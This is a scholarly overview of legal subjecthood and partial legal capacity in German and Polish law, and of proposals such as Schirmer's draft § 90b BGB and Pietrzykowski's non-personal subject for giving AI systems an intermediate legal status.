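# Legal subjecthood, legal personhood and proposals for an intermediate legal status for AI

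## Legal subjects and legal persons in German and Polish law

A legal subject is anything that the law treats as able to hold at least some rights or duties, such as the right to own a house, inherit or sue, or the duty to pay a debt. This status is called legal subjecthood. In European private law, nearly all legal subjects are either human beings (natural persons) or organisations, such as companies and foundations, that a statute recognises as legal persons. Most of the rest of the world is classed as things, over which subjects have rights. Civil lawyers have long argued about whether something can hold rights and duties without being a person in law, and German and Polish law both allow it. The categories they use for this were developed for partnerships, unborn children and blocks of flats, but since about 2014 some jurists have also drawn on this possibility in debates on the status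 of AI systems.

### Capacity, subjecthood and personhood

Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*, *zdolność prawna*) is the ability to hold rights and duties. Under § 1 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), a human being's legal capacity begins on the completion of birth, and Article 8 of the Polish Civil Code likewise gives every human being legal capacity from the moment of birth. A newborn has it in full and can therefore own a house, but cannot sell it. Selling requires capacity to act (*Geschäftsfähigkeit*, *zdolność do czynności prawnych*), the ability to change one's legal position by one's own acts, such as making a contract. Under §§ 104 and 105 BGB, which LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract* (2021) gives in English, a child under seven is incapable of contracting and any declaration of intent from such a child is void, so someone else has to act on the child's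 behalf.

A joint-stock company also has legal capacity. Under Article 37 of the Polish code, an organisation becomes a legal person when it is entered in the appropriate register, unless a special provision sets a different rule. The company acts through its organs, such as a management board. It can own property, owe debts and litigate much as a human being can, but it cannot marry or adopt.

Legal personhood is the full status that the child and the company share. An organisation has it only if a statute calls it a legal person. Rębisz (2024), in *Podmiotowość prawna sztucznej inteligencji*, a doctoral thesis from Rzeszów on the legal subjecthood of AI, describes this status as the product of a legislature that decides for itself which entities to call legal persons. Capacity concerns the rights and duties an entity can hold, so an organisation could logically have either capacity or personhood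 without the other.

The terms "legal subject" and "legal person" can differ in scope. According to *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022), the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny introduced *Rechtssubjekt* (legal subject) as an umbrella term for human beings and for corporations and similar associations. Common lawyers find the phrase odd and tend to speak of legal persons, by which they often mean artificial ones. Savigny saw no third group of legal subjects. According to *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (Gruber, 2014), his premise was that every legal relation is between one person and another.

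Later writers loosened this. Gruber starts from the legal sociologist Eugen Ehrlich, who in 1909 defined legal capacity as the ability to enter into legally guaranteed relations together with the opportunity to enjoy legally protected advantage. Ehrlich thought his own definition was vague because a thousand years of history had shaped the concept. Gruber infers from it that taking part in legal relations and enjoying legal protection are different things, and that an entity can have more or less of either. On this view, there are many legal capacities of varying scope.

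### Partial legal capacity in Germany

In the 1930s, German jurists named this narrower kind of legal capacity *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* (partial legal capacity). Mocanu reports its definition as the status of a human being or an association of human beings that has legal capacity only under specific legal rules and otherwise has neither rights nor duties. Mocanu names no author for the definition, but it is usually attributed to the public lawyer Hans Julius Wolff, which is consistent with the publication of his *Organschaft und juristische Person* in 1933.

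Under this definition, a partial legal subject can hold only the rights that specific rules assign to it, whereas a full legal subject can hold any right unless a rule excludes it. Partial status is a gain for an association that previously had no capacity, but a threat to human beings, whose full capacity under § 1 BGB depends on birth alone. Mocanu notes that a distorted form of the concept served to disenfranchise the Jewish population in practice. Among the laws of the period that Rębisz lists, the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 restricted the political rights of Jews and forbade them to marry citizens "of German or related blood". Further measures barred them from running workshops and retail businesses and confiscated their property. A doctrine that allows some human beings to have only the rights that particular rules assign to them is well suited to such a programme.

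The concept outlived this use because courts applied it to other entities that lack full capacity from the start, such as the unborn child. Legal capacity begins at birth, but § 1923(2) BGB treats the unborn child as capable of inheriting, and Gruber adds that § 823(1), the general tort provision, protects it against prenatal damage to health. Gruber concludes that the unborn human being has partial legal capacity from conception onwards. The child has only the rights that such provisions give it.

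The other surviving example is the company that its founders have set up but not yet registered (*Vorgesellschaft*). Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, calls it a classic example: it is a legal subject only as far as the process of formation requires, for instance to conclude sales or employment contracts, and its subjecthood stops wherever a legal position presupposes registration. Mocanu describes it as an entity of its own kind, subject to its articles of association and to the statute on the relevant type of company, except for the rules that depend on registration. Romanian law has a comparable concept called "anticipatory legal capacity". Mocanu also observes that the unborn child and the unregistered company are both entities in the making. Their status is a stage on the way to personhood, which makes them slightly awkward models for anything meant to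 remain a partial subject permanently.

Two further examples, the civil-law partnership and the homeowners' association, looked better in this respect, because they were permanent. Both have since changed.

The civil-law partnership (*Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts*) is the simplest form of association in German law, in which a few people agree to pursue a common purpose. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Personengesellschaftsrechts* (2021), the government describes the partnership originally envisaged by the BGB as a form of joint ownership without legal capacity, founded for a limited number of transactions. In practice, however, many partnerships were meant to last and had purposes that they could pursue only by dealing with outsiders as partnerships. In response, the Federal Court of Justice held on 29 January 2001 that a partnership has legal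 capacity insofar as it creates its own rights and duties by taking part in legal dealings, and that within the same limits it can sue and be sued. In December 2008 the court also allowed partnerships to be entered in the land register.

The words "insofar as" gave the partnership only partial legal capacity, and Gruber cites the 2001 ruling for the partnership's "limited legal subjectivity". The legislature had already moved in the same direction in June 2000 with § 14 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (BGB), which defines business undertakings and lists partnerships with legal capacity separately from natural and legal persons. Two English translations blur this distinction. The version of § 14(2) in Gruber's paper refers to a partnership "with legal personality", and another translation of the BGB refers to a "legally competent company". The German adjective is *rechtsfähig*, meaning "having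 legal capacity", and the provision matters because it does not make the partnership a legal person.

For two decades the courts treated partnerships as having legal capacity, although the code's own chapter on partnerships denied it. By 2021 the government conceded that users could often no longer find the governing law in the statute. The reform has been in force since 1 January 2024. As Fest (2026) sets out in lecture slides, § 705(2) BGB now distinguishes partnerships with legal capacity from those without it. A partnership with capacity can acquire land by contract or by inheritance. It has this capacity whether or not the partners enter it in the new partnership register, but they must do so before it can appear in the land register. A partnership without capacity only governs the relations between the partners, and under § 740 it has no assets (Lexmea, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*). The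 old "insofar as" qualification no longer applies, so a given partnership either has legal capacity or lacks it.

The homeowners' association went through the same change more abruptly. People who own flats in one building share the roof, the stairwell and the land, and someone has to handle joint business such as buying heating oil. According to the handbook chapter *Teilrechtsfähigkeit der Eigentümergemeinschaft*, the Federal Court of Justice surprised lawyers and owners in 2005 by holding that their association has legal capacity in wide areas. The legislature wrote this into § 10 of the Condominium Act (*Wohnungseigentumsgesetz*) with effect from 1 July 2007. The association's legal capacity was partial because it could acquire rights and take on duties only within the management of the common property.

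The 2020 reform removed this restriction on legal capacity. The new § 9a gives the association legal capacity, and capacity to sue and be sued, without the clause about management. In the explanatory memorandum to its Bundestag bill, the government wrote that restricting legal capacity to an association's purpose is "foreign to German law". The reform also made the "association in the making" unnecessary. Judges had devised this construct to cover the period before the first buyer's title was registered.

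Gruber could correctly cite both bodies as partial subjects in 2014. Mocanu still classified them that way in 2022, but § 9a had already replaced the old rule and the classification no longer held. Both bodies now have legal capacity outright, although the statute does not call them legal persons. This leaves the unborn child and the unregistered company as the clear German cases of capacity limited in scope.

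The government's remark may also apply beyond blocks of flats. If German law does not tailor an association's capacity to its purpose, then current German law offers less support than the older lists of examples suggest for the idea of a subject with exactly the rights its function needs. Mocanu describes a similar difficulty in company law. A company's articles could in theory confine it to its stated object, but founders draft them so broadly that a challenge on this ground generally fails. However, the government's remark comes from an explanatory note to a bill, which is not a rule, and it concerns associations. It does not affect the unborn child, whose position rests on particular provisions and not on a statement of purpose.

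### "Defective legal persons" in Poland

Polish lawyers approached the matter through terminology. The 1945 decree on the law of persons and the 1950 act on the general provisions of civil law recognised only natural and legal persons, but some entities had never fitted neatly into either category. Rębisz traces the problem back to the interwar Commercial Code, under which general and limited partnerships could acquire rights, incur obligations, sue and be sued, although no provision made them legal persons. Several writers of the time concluded that they must nevertheless have legal capacity. State enterprises added a further anomaly after the war, because under a 1947 decree they became legal persons once they had been separated from the administration and registered. An enterprise could therefore have some independence in assets and accounts without legal personhood.

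In a commentary on a Supreme Court judgment of 21 March 1964, the civil lawyer Aleksander Wolter wrote that organisations without the "label" of legal persons undoubtedly take part in civil-law dealings. He called them "defective legal persons" (*ułomne osoby prawne*), and the term stuck. Wolter kept to this view after the Civil Code of 1964 came into force, but others rejected it, and the Supreme Court wavered. In January 1990 a panel of seven judges endorsed the strict division into natural and legal persons, but that December the court ruled against that division.

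The legislature ended the dispute with Article 33¹ § 1 of the Civil Code, in force since 25 September 2003. Under this provision, the rules on legal persons apply, with any necessary adjustments, to organisational units that are not legal persons but to which a statute grants legal capacity. Although Article 1 of the code still refers only to relations between natural and legal persons, Rębisz considers it beyond doubt that Polish civil law now has three kinds of subject.

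A partnership, such as the general partnership (*spółka jawna*), is a defective legal person. Under Article 8 of the Commercial Companies Code, it may in its own name acquire rights (including ownership of land), incur obligations, sue and be sued. A joint-stock company (*spółka akcyjna*) can do the same things, but Article 12 makes it a legal person on registration. Rębisz infers that, for organisations, the distinction between defective and proper legal persons is superfluous and of no practical use.

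Under Article 33¹ § 2 of the Polish Civil Code, the members of an organisational unit that has legal capacity but is not a legal person bear subsidiary liability for its obligations, unless a separate provision states otherwise. This liability arises when the unit becomes insolvent. A partnership can hold the same rights as a joint-stock company, but its creditors can then claim against its partners, whereas a company's shareholders risk only the money they invested. German law also makes members liable. The 2024 reform left partners in a civil-law partnership personally liable without limit, and § 9a(4) of the Condominium Act makes each homeowner liable to the association's creditors in proportion to their share (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2020). In all three cases, the entity has broad legal capacity without the title of legal person, and the arrangement depends on its having members who are liable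 for its debts.

Poland's Civil Law Codification Commission once proposed to drop the separate category of defective legal persons. Its draft of a new first book of the Civil Code defined a legal person as an organisation that a statute either expressly recognises as one or grants legal capacity. Every defective legal person would therefore have become a legal person. Article 33¹ was still in force when Rębisz wrote in 2024, so Polish legislation still acknowledged that an organisation can have legal capacity without being a legal person.

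### The dispute over subjecthood and capacity

It is less clear whether an entity can also have legal subjecthood without legal capacity, or vice versa. No Polish statute defines these terms or personhood, and commentators disagree about how they relate.

Wolter treated legal subjecthood and legal capacity as the same thing and used the terms interchangeably. Maksymilian Pazdan holds that legal capacity decides whether an entity is a legal subject, although subjecthood is the "richer and more complex" notion. Stanisław Dmowski instead treats capacity as abstract and wide, and subjecthood as belonging to a concrete legal relation. R. Majda thinks that the two are different but can't be precisely separated. Rębisz agrees with Majda and adds that the lack of a precise distinction doesn't hinder courts, since they always deal with a particular relation on particular facts.

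Paweł Księżak disagrees with all of them. According to Rożnowska (2023), in *Dobra osobiste sztucznej inteligencji a doktrynalna konstrukcja ochrony dóbr osobistych*, he holds that some entities have legal subjecthood without legal capacity, such as the unborn child, some animals and, in certain foreign legal systems, rivers. This sounds like a contradiction if a legal subject is a holder of rights or duties, because an entity without legal capacity can hold neither. It makes better sense if "subject" also covers whatever the law protects for its own sake. The Polish Animal Protection Act of 1997 gives this idea some support. It states that an animal, as a living being capable of suffering, is not a thing, and that human beings owe it respect, protection and care, but it does not say what an animal is instead. Rożnowska agrees that the terms are not synonyms, but points out that Księżak's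 view is hard to reconcile with Pazdan's, because if capacity decides subjecthood, one cannot also maintain that the unborn child is a legal subject in every legal system.

Polish and German law protect the unborn child through nearly the same provisions, but scholars describe the child's legal status in four different terms, all of which fit those provisions. Under Article 927 § 2 of the Polish Civil Code, a child conceived before the testator's death inherits if born alive, and under Article 446¹ the child can from birth claim compensation for harm suffered earlier. A court can also appoint a guardian for the child's future rights. Between 1993 and 1997 the code also stated that a conceived child has legal capacity, with property rights conditional on live birth, but the legislature repealed that provision. Some Polish authors still read the remaining rules as conferring conditional legal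 capacity. Rębisz, relying on the wording of Article 8 and on the repeal, argues that the child has only protected interests and no legal capacity. Księżak considers the child a legal subject without legal capacity. Gruber concludes from the corresponding German provisions that the child has partial legal capacity.

Rębisz does give a reason for keeping the terms separate. In 1997 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal held that legal capacity under the Civil Code is purely functional and concerns only civil-law institutions. Rębisz argues that a human being's subjecthood extends to every branch of law and derives from inherent dignity, whereas legal capacity comes from the legislature. This argument works for human beings, but it does not explain the subjecthood of a partnership, which has no inherent dignity and is a legal subject only by statute.

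Whether the law calls an entity a person is a separate question from how many rights and duties it can hold. The law calls neither a Polish general partnership nor a German company awaiting registration a person, but the partnership has broad capacity, while the company has only partial capacity, limited to what its formation requires. A jurist who argues from the Polish partnership can therefore propose a new kind of subject with nearly all the property rights of a company and still deny that it is a person. A jurist who argues from German partial capacity has to list and justify each right. Proposals for AI have drawn on both models, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

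| Entity | Does the law call it a person? | How many rights and duties can it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn child (Germany, Poland) | Yes, a natural person | All that a human being can hold |
| Joint-stock company (Germany, Poland) | Yes, a legal person | Broad: property, contracts, litigation |
| General partnership (Poland) | No | Broad: property including land, contracts, litigation |
| Civil-law partnership with legal capacity (Germany, since 2024) | No | Broad: property including land, contracts, litigation |
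| Homeowners' association (Germany, since the 2020 reform) | No | Broad: the limit to managing the common property has gone |
| Company awaiting registration (Germany) | No | Limited to what its formation requires |
| Unborn child (Germany) | No | Limited to specific rules, such as those on inheritance and prenatal injury |

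## Schirmer's proposal of partial legal capacity for AI, 2014–2022

*AI as Legal Persons* (Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, 2025) traces the idea of giving machines partial legal status back to the 1980s. Willick, writing on American constitutional law, proposed a "partial personality" under which a computer could be a person for particular legal purposes, as enslaved people had been. German law already had a doctrine of partial legal capacity, but Gruber noted in 2014 that it played no significant role in information technology law. Writers in that field were more likely to ask how far an Internet domain or a virtual object counts as a thing in law.

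Gruber came to the subject through electronic commerce, where it is often hard to say who did what because people, accounts and software act together. He draws on Kant, who defined a person as someone to whom actions can be imputed. On Gruber's reading, the author of an act is whoever the law attributes it to, and attribution does not require a human individual. In one of his cases, from 2009, a man kept his eBay login details in a desk that his wife could also use, and she offered a "Cartier style" necklace through his account. The Federal Court of Justice treated him as if he had acted himself, because an account holder who fails to protect the login leaves others unable to tell whom they are dealing with.

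The ruling fits Gruber's general point, since the court separated the author of the act from the individual who typed the words. But the court did so without creating a new legal subject, because it could hold a careless human responsible. The difficulty arises when software produces a declaration and its user has not been careless.

Jan-Erik Schirmer, a private lawyer who now teaches at the European University Viadrina, asked what status such software should have. The first work on the subject in Schirmer's publication list is a 2016 article in *JuristenZeitung*, "Rechtsfähige Roboter?" ("Robots with legal capacity?"). Schirmer's answer is in the title of an October 2019 blog post, "Digital legal subjects? Yes, but only partly", published three days after Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, called for a separate status for software agents. Schirmer also published a second article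 in *JuristenZeitung* and a short English summary that year, followed by a chapter in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Wischmeyer and Rademacher, 2020), which presents partial legal capacity to foreign readers as a status "made in Germany".

### The humanization trap

Schirmer agrees with supporters of personhood that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody is responsible under existing rules for what a system does, and that personhood could solve many of the doctrinal problems. Suppose a program orders goods on terms its user neither set nor foresaw. The user never declared an intent to contract on those terms, and a program that is legally a thing cannot declare one, so it is unclear how a contract was formed. If the program were a person, it could have made the declaration.

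He objects to everything else that personhood would bring. In Western legal systems, he argues, personhood is above all a moral matter, because morality demands that the law recognise human beings, and to some extent their associations, as persons. Making AI systems persons would put them on the same legal level as human beings. Because the law presumes that a person can hold any particular right, legislators would also have to explain why AI systems should not have worker protection or constitutional rights. Schirmer calls this the humanization trap.

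Partial legal capacity reverses the burden of justification. Legislators have to justify each right they remove from full personhood, but under partial capacity they have to justify each right they add, by showing that the subject's function requires it. An AI system would have no right to paid holidays, for example, unless someone showed that it needed them to do its job.

Schirmer describes today's autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants" that act autonomously but on someone else's behalf. A self-driving car transports its occupant, and a trading algorithm trades on the account of whoever deploys it. He therefore argues that they should be legal subjects only as far as their role as servants requires. He does not claim that this is the best possible solution, but he thinks it gains time, and he compares it to driving no faster than one can see ahead.

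The presumption is the most doubtful step. Companies are already legal persons, and nobody has had to rebut a claim that they are employees or may marry. Employment law protects human beings who work under someone else's direction, and legal personhood has never brought a company within those rules. Hanzl and Reinisch's *Rechtsfähigkeit von KI* (2021), a chapter in an Austrian handbook, cites the Swiss authors Zobl and Lysakowski, who likewise assume that electronic persons, like companies, would have no right to life or to a family. Constitutional rights are a better example for Schirmer. Article 19(3) of the German Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right permits, so a new kind of legal person would at least have an initial argument for claiming them.

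### A draft for the Civil Code

According to Hanzl and Reinisch, Schirmer's 2019 article in *JuristenZeitung* divides legal subjects into persons and non-persons with legal capacity. The second group is a catch-all for entities suitable as a "communicative reference point". If an entity can take in information, process it and interact with its surroundings, the law can address it directly. He thinks that autonomous systems generally pass this test. On a literal reading, a modern lift passes it too, so the servant function must largely determine what such a subject can do.

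Schirmer proposes a new § 90b BGB. Its first sentence would read "Autonomous systems are not persons". The second would apply the rules on auxiliary persons to them, with the necessary changes, unless the law provides otherwise. Auxiliary persons are people through whom someone else acts, such as employees and representatives. The draft copies the pattern of § 90a, adopted in 1990, under which animals are not things but are subject to the rules on things.

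The proposed § 90b would let an AI system make its own declaration as its user's representative when forming a contract. Under § 164 BGB, a representative makes their own declaration in the name of a principal, and the resulting contract binds the principal. A thing cannot be a representative, so lawyers now have to treat a program's output as its user's declaration, however little the user knew about it. Under § 90b, the user would still be the party to the contract, so the system would not need the capacity to take on the contract itself. German law already allows a twelve-year-old to represent an adult, because the contract does not bind the child.

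Schirmer also says that servant status could help in criminal law, but his summary gives no example. The benefit is harder to see there, because German criminal law does not even punish companies, and a court could take nothing away from a system without property or liberty. At most, the status might help to describe the relation between the system and the human defendant.

The draft departs slightly from the principle of adding rights one by one. It applies a whole body of rules at once and leaves it to other provisions to make exceptions, so it still works by subtraction, though from a much smaller set. Most of these rules concern what the principal owes to outsiders, so they do not lead towards rights such as paid holidays or free speech. But anyone who thinks a particular rule on human helpers does not suit software would have to argue for an exception.

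### What a purchasing agent would need

For example, a bakery might use an AI purchasing agent to compare offers, negotiate with suppliers and order flour and packaging. The agent's purpose is to make declarations for the bakery, so this capacity clearly passes the test. The agent may also write a detailed specification for new cake boxes. If that text is protected by copyright at all, the agent does not need to own the copyright, because its task is complete once the supplier has the specification. It also does not need limits on working hours, which protect the health and free time of human workers.

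A separate right to free speech would add nothing for the agent, though this is slightly less obvious because an agent that could not send messages would be useless. The messages are the bakery's business communications, so if a public authority banned them, the bakery could challenge the ban in its own name.

Money is the most contested item. The agent pays from the bakery's account, so it needs no money of its own. Hanzl and Reinisch report that Brigitta Zöchling-Jud, writing on Austrian law, rejects legal capacity for robots altogether on similar grounds. She argues that robots never act in their own economic interest, so they have no reason to own assets, and that legal capacity serves no purpose without assets. She adds that lawyers can attribute declarations without giving robots legal capacity. Thomas Riehm, a German critic, similarly holds that the central function of a new subject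 in private law is to separate one pool of assets from another. He also objects to dividing up legal capacity and doubts that even a partial version would close every responsibility gap.

These objections have some force against a servant that owns nothing. Its legal status would serve only to attribute its declarations to the bakery, and a rule could do that directly, much as the court did in the eBay case. Schirmer's version does describe events more truthfully, since it does not treat the agent's 3 a.m. order for 400 kilograms of rye flour as the baker's own decision. It also lets the law of representation apply, including its limits on authority. But when a human representative exceeds those limits, the supplier can often claim against the representative personally, whereas the same claim against the purchasing agent would be worthless because it owns nothing.

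The result of the test also depends on how broadly one describes the function. An agent that only passes on orders needs no money, but if its job is to secure the best price, the bakery could argue that it needs a balance of its own, since this might help it pay deposits within seconds. Mocanu suggests recording the functions of AI systems in a register to prevent abuse. That would make the function easier to prove, but whoever registers the agent would still have reason to describe it as broadly as possible, as company founders do in their articles.

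### A smaller personhood

Mocanu regards partial legal capacity as a possible answer for AI but doubts that it is an alternative to personhood. Mocanu argues that partial capacity is coherent only if personhood consists of separable parts, because an all-or-nothing concept of personhood cannot explain a status that gains rights one at a time. If personhood does consist of separable parts, a partial subject may simply be a person with fewer of them.

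This reply relies on the bundle theory of the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who applies it to AI in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019). Lawyers usually define a legal person as a being that can hold rights and duties. Kurki objects that, under modern theories of rights, this definition picks out the wrong beings. If rights are legally protected interests, animals and foetuses have some, although lawyers do not usually count them as persons. Everyone counts small children as persons, but they have no rights if rights are powers to control other people's duties.

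Kurki therefore treats legal personhood as a cluster of legal positions, which he calls incidents. None of them is necessary or sufficient on its own. Passive incidents consist of claims against others, so a newborn can have them. Active incidents require the ability to perform legal acts or bear responsibility. Mocanu explains that Kurki examines AI in three contexts: whether a system has value for its own sake, whether it can be liable, and whether it can operate in commerce. A system without value of its own could still hold claims as the administrator of a project defined by humans, such as a foundation. In commerce, Kurki places systems on a scale from tool to representative to legal person, depending on how much supervision they need.

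The middle position on this scale closely resembles Schirmer's servant, and it comes before legal personhood. So even on Kurki's theory, the bakery's agent would not necessarily be a limited legal person. On what Novelli and colleagues call the singularist view, one right or duty is enough for personhood, so the agent would become a person as soon as it held any legal position, and the first sentence of § 90b would be false. On the cluster view, personhood requires a large group of roles, including owning property, making contracts, suing and being liable. The agent would have only one of these roles, and only on the bakery's behalf.

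Schirmer's distinction therefore holds on the cluster view if a cluster has a minimum size. Mocanu points out that this minimum is hard to find. The difficulty is the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Likewise, adding a single right never seems to turn a few separate rights into a cluster, so any threshold for personhood looks arbitrary.

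Mocanu instead proposes a gradient, comparing it to colour models in which different amounts of red, green and blue produce different colours. An entity's place on the gradient depends on the number and kinds of rights and duties it has, so it can be a person for some purposes only. Mocanu draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Anne Finch Conway, whose work suggests that some creatures are more fully persons than others. Under this proposal, a legislature still cannot strip human beings of their human rights, wherever it places other entities. Mocanu presents this as a first sketch and leaves open whether there is a threshold. The gradient describes partial statuses more naturally than a bundle does, but a court could not use it to determine where personhood begins.

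A court would often not need to decide whether an AI agent is a servant, a small bundle of legal capacities or a lesser kind of person. The rule about declarations, for example, determines whether the bakery's agent can make one, however the agent is classified. The word "person" matters where another provision attaches consequences to it, as Article 19(3) of the Basic Law does. There, Schirmer's label could block an argument for further rights.

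How much a label can achieve is uncertain. Mocanu notes that many European legal systems now say that animals are not things but still treat them much like goods, and that campaigners complain that the change is purely formal. Labelling AI systems "not persons" may likewise do little to prevent claims on their behalf, and the rules that accompany the label would matter more.

### Masters and interests

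Schirmer's servant premise dates from 2019. In 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some delegate parts of them to other agents. This greater autonomy is consistent with the premise, because Schirmer's servants are already autonomous and are servants because they act on someone else's behalf. The purchasing agent would still be buying flour for the bakery even if it negotiated for a week without anyone there reading its messages.

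It has become harder to say who the master is. One company trains the underlying model and sets limits that the bakery cannot change. A second company may build the purchasing software and run it on its own servers, while the bakery supplies only a budget and some instructions. If the agent favours one flour mill because of its training, it is still buying for the bakery, but the bakery had no control over that preference. Rules on auxiliary persons are designed for a principal who has chosen a helper and can give the helper orders. With AI agents, several parties may share the principal's role, and § 90b has no rule for dividing it.

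The premise would fail completely for a system with interests of its own. Schirmer says that almost no existing systems purposefully pursue such interests. He can imagine future systems that need protection, particularly from their masters, but does not consider this urgent. His function test would do little to protect such systems, because it identifies the rights a system needs in order to serve, and these will rarely include protection against the person it serves.

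A legislature could still add such a right for the system's own sake. Novelli and colleagues call this a non-instrumental reason for legal status, whereas an instrumental reason appeals to human benefit. Schirmer's case for partial capacity is instrumental throughout. Legislators who accept a non-instrumental reason bring back the moral argument he wanted to exclude. Gruber likewise connects legal protection with questions of dignity.

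The humanization trap would not return in full, because a rule against mistreating a system would not create a presumption that it may vote or own land, and the legislature could still add rights one at a time. But the burden of justifying each right, which does no harm to a program without interests, would disadvantage a being that could be harmed. Willick's comparison with enslaved people is apt because Roman law let slaves transact business for their owners but still allowed the owners to sell them.

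## Polish proposals for AI as a legal subject without personhood, 2015–2025

Schirmer could set aside the interests of AI systems because his proposal concerned only their usefulness to human beings. Polish authors, however, use the word *podmiotowość* (subjecthood) in three senses. Some mean protection for a being that can be harmed. Others mean a role that an entity already plays in social life, or a capacity that the legislature grants because it is convenient. An AI system may fit one sense but not another. For example, a companion robot that feels nothing may have a social role but no interests to protect, and a purchasing agent may need to make contracts without being anyone's companion.

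Jankowska (2015), in *Podmiotowość prawna sztucznej inteligencji?*, surveyed the mostly foreign literature and concluded that new legal constructs were unnecessary for the time being. She reported demanding conditions for full legal standing from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the legal theory of artificial agents. An agent should have intellectual capacity, understand and obey legal duties, respond to sanctions, and be able to make contracts and own property. Jankowska thought one could easily dispute whether any system met these conditions, since much depends on how one reads the terms.

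Jankowska therefore suggested starting from cases in which giving an agent rights and duties would make trade easier or solve a legal problem, but she found it hard to name any. German courts had managed without a new legal subject. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice held a doctor liable for complications after surgery by the robot Robodoc if he had not warned the patient about them. A year later a Munich court found that a driver who relied blindly on a parking program had been careless. Both cases involved a person at fault, so they offer little guidance on harm for which nobody is to blame. Jankowska expected the question to matter more once agents traded with one another and made their own decisions. Agents have since become far more independent, but meeting her test still requires a case in which the new status would help.

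### A single right for beings with interests

The legal philosopher Tomasz Pietrzykowski wrote *Ludzkie, niezbyt ludzkie* (2016), a book-length essay on legal subjecthood. His best-known contribution to the field is the non-personal subject, a category between persons and things that he designed mainly for animals. Unlike a thing, a non-personal subject has interests of its own, but it cannot hold most of the rights that persons have. Its only right is to be taken into account, which means that anyone whose decision may substantially affect it has to consider its vital interests.

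This is a right to have one's interests considered, without a guarantee of any particular result. A ministry drafting rules on transporting pigs would have to weigh the pigs' interest in water and space, but it could still allow the journey. The right is weak in that sense, though it reaches further than partial legal capacity because it covers decisions that no legislature has listed in advance.

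Elżanowski and Pietrzykowski (2013), in *Animals as Non-personal Carriers*, proposed a legal status based on felt experience. It would give limited rights to vertebrates, and possibly to other animals if science recognises that they too are subjects of experience. Pietrzykowski distrusts the idea of animal dignity and would rather base the law on scientific theories of sentience, the nervous structures behind emotion and cognition, and the needs typical of a species. Such a status can be extended to more animals as evidence of sentience emerges. Rożnowska notes that the Polish Animal Protection Act covers only vertebrates, which until recently most scientists considered the only animals able to suffer. A 2010 EU directive on animal experiments also covers cephalopods, such as octopuses, because there is evidence that they feel pain and distress.

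The status would not benefit an AI that feels nothing. The bakery's purchasing agent has targets, such as a low price for flour, but missing them isn't bad for the agent itself, so an official told to consider its interests would have none to consider. Nor would the status help the bakery, since a right to consideration doesn't enable anyone to make a contract.

An AI whose experience is unknown is a harder case. It has no evolved nervous system and belongs to no species with typical needs, so the evidence that Pietrzykowski relies on for animals is missing, though this does not show that the AI lacks experience. The system's own statements do not settle the matter either, because, as Chłopecki (2021) points out in *Sztuczna inteligencja*, a robot will answer "I am conscious" if it is programmed to. One could extend the right to beings that might have interests, but decision-makers would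 then have to weigh interests whose content nobody knows. Pietrzykowski's category offers a legal status for a sentient AI, but whether any AI is sentient has to be established separately.

Rożnowska distinguishes subjecthood that the law recognises from subjecthood that it grants. Like Rębisz, she bases human subjecthood on inherent dignity, which the law only has to protect. *Legal* subjecthood is a lawyers' construct, and a legal system can also grant it for purely practical reasons, such as the needs of commerce, without recognising anything that already existed. The law could recognise the subjecthood of an AI whose self-awareness was close to a human being's. An AI with less self-awareness might have a status like that of animals, which she also regards as recognised. An AI with none could have only the status that the legislature chose to grant. Refusing recognition may therefore be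 a mistake about the being, while declining to grant a useful status is only a policy choice.

### Subjecthood as a social fact

Księżak, who separates legal subjecthood from legal capacity, argued in a 2017 essay that the distinction matters particularly for AI. If an entity can be a subject without having capacity, something other than a grant of capacity must make it a subject. His co-author Sylwia Wojtczak argues in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* (2021) that legal subjecthood follows instead from a social fact, namely that an entity takes part in social life or is at least present in it.

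She rejects sentience and reason as criteria. Some human beings have little of either and are still legal subjects, and New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as one. Nobody has direct access to another's experience, either. She also objects to ranking animals, AI systems, companies and human beings by their resemblance to humans and granting rights by rank.

Someone can be present in social life without being active. Wojtczak writes that if her brother were in a coma, his wife would still be her sister-in-law, but if society treated him as absent, the whole network of relations would change. A fine painting, by contrast, has value but does not change how people are related to one another.

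Rożnowska uses a similar patient to reach a different conclusion. In 2015 the Polish Supreme Court held that a person in a vegetative state can receive compensation for harm even without feeling any suffering. Rożnowska thinks this is not a precedent for protecting the reputation or other personal interests of an unconscious AI, because the patient is protected on the basis of inherent human dignity. Wojtczak holds that the patient counts because of their place among other people, which an AI could in principle also have. Much of the disagreement over unconscious AI depends on which explanation of the patient's status is right. An advantage of Rożnowska's is that it also protects a patient with no relatives or visitors, although Wojtczak would reply that even meagre social bonds are enough.

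Wojtczak thinks AI already has a social role or soon will. Its autonomy matters less to her than its influence on people. Even the most autonomous car is only a means of transport, but a chatbot under human supervision may lead someone to sign a contract or to give up the idea of suicide. She also observes that people worry about someone who treats a teddy bear as a living companion, but hardly anyone objects when care homes use robots to keep older people company.

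Wojtczak does not treat presence in social life as sufficient for legal subjecthood. She considers subjecthood the natural consequence when society values a participant for its own sake, but if society values it only as useful, the degree and quality of that usefulness decide whether it should receive any subjecthood. She places today's AI in the useful group, alongside companies and, historically, Roman slaves, so somebody still has to show that making AI systems subjects would be worthwhile. This brings her closer to Schirmer than the language of social facts suggests.

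She calls subjecthood "gradable, discrete, discontinuous, multifaceted, and fluid", meaning that it consists of different elements, such as rights, duties and competences. A lawmaker can usually add or remove these elements, but human rights are an exception. She also adds a fourth kind of subject to the three that Rębisz finds in Polish law: other entities with some legal protection, such as animals.

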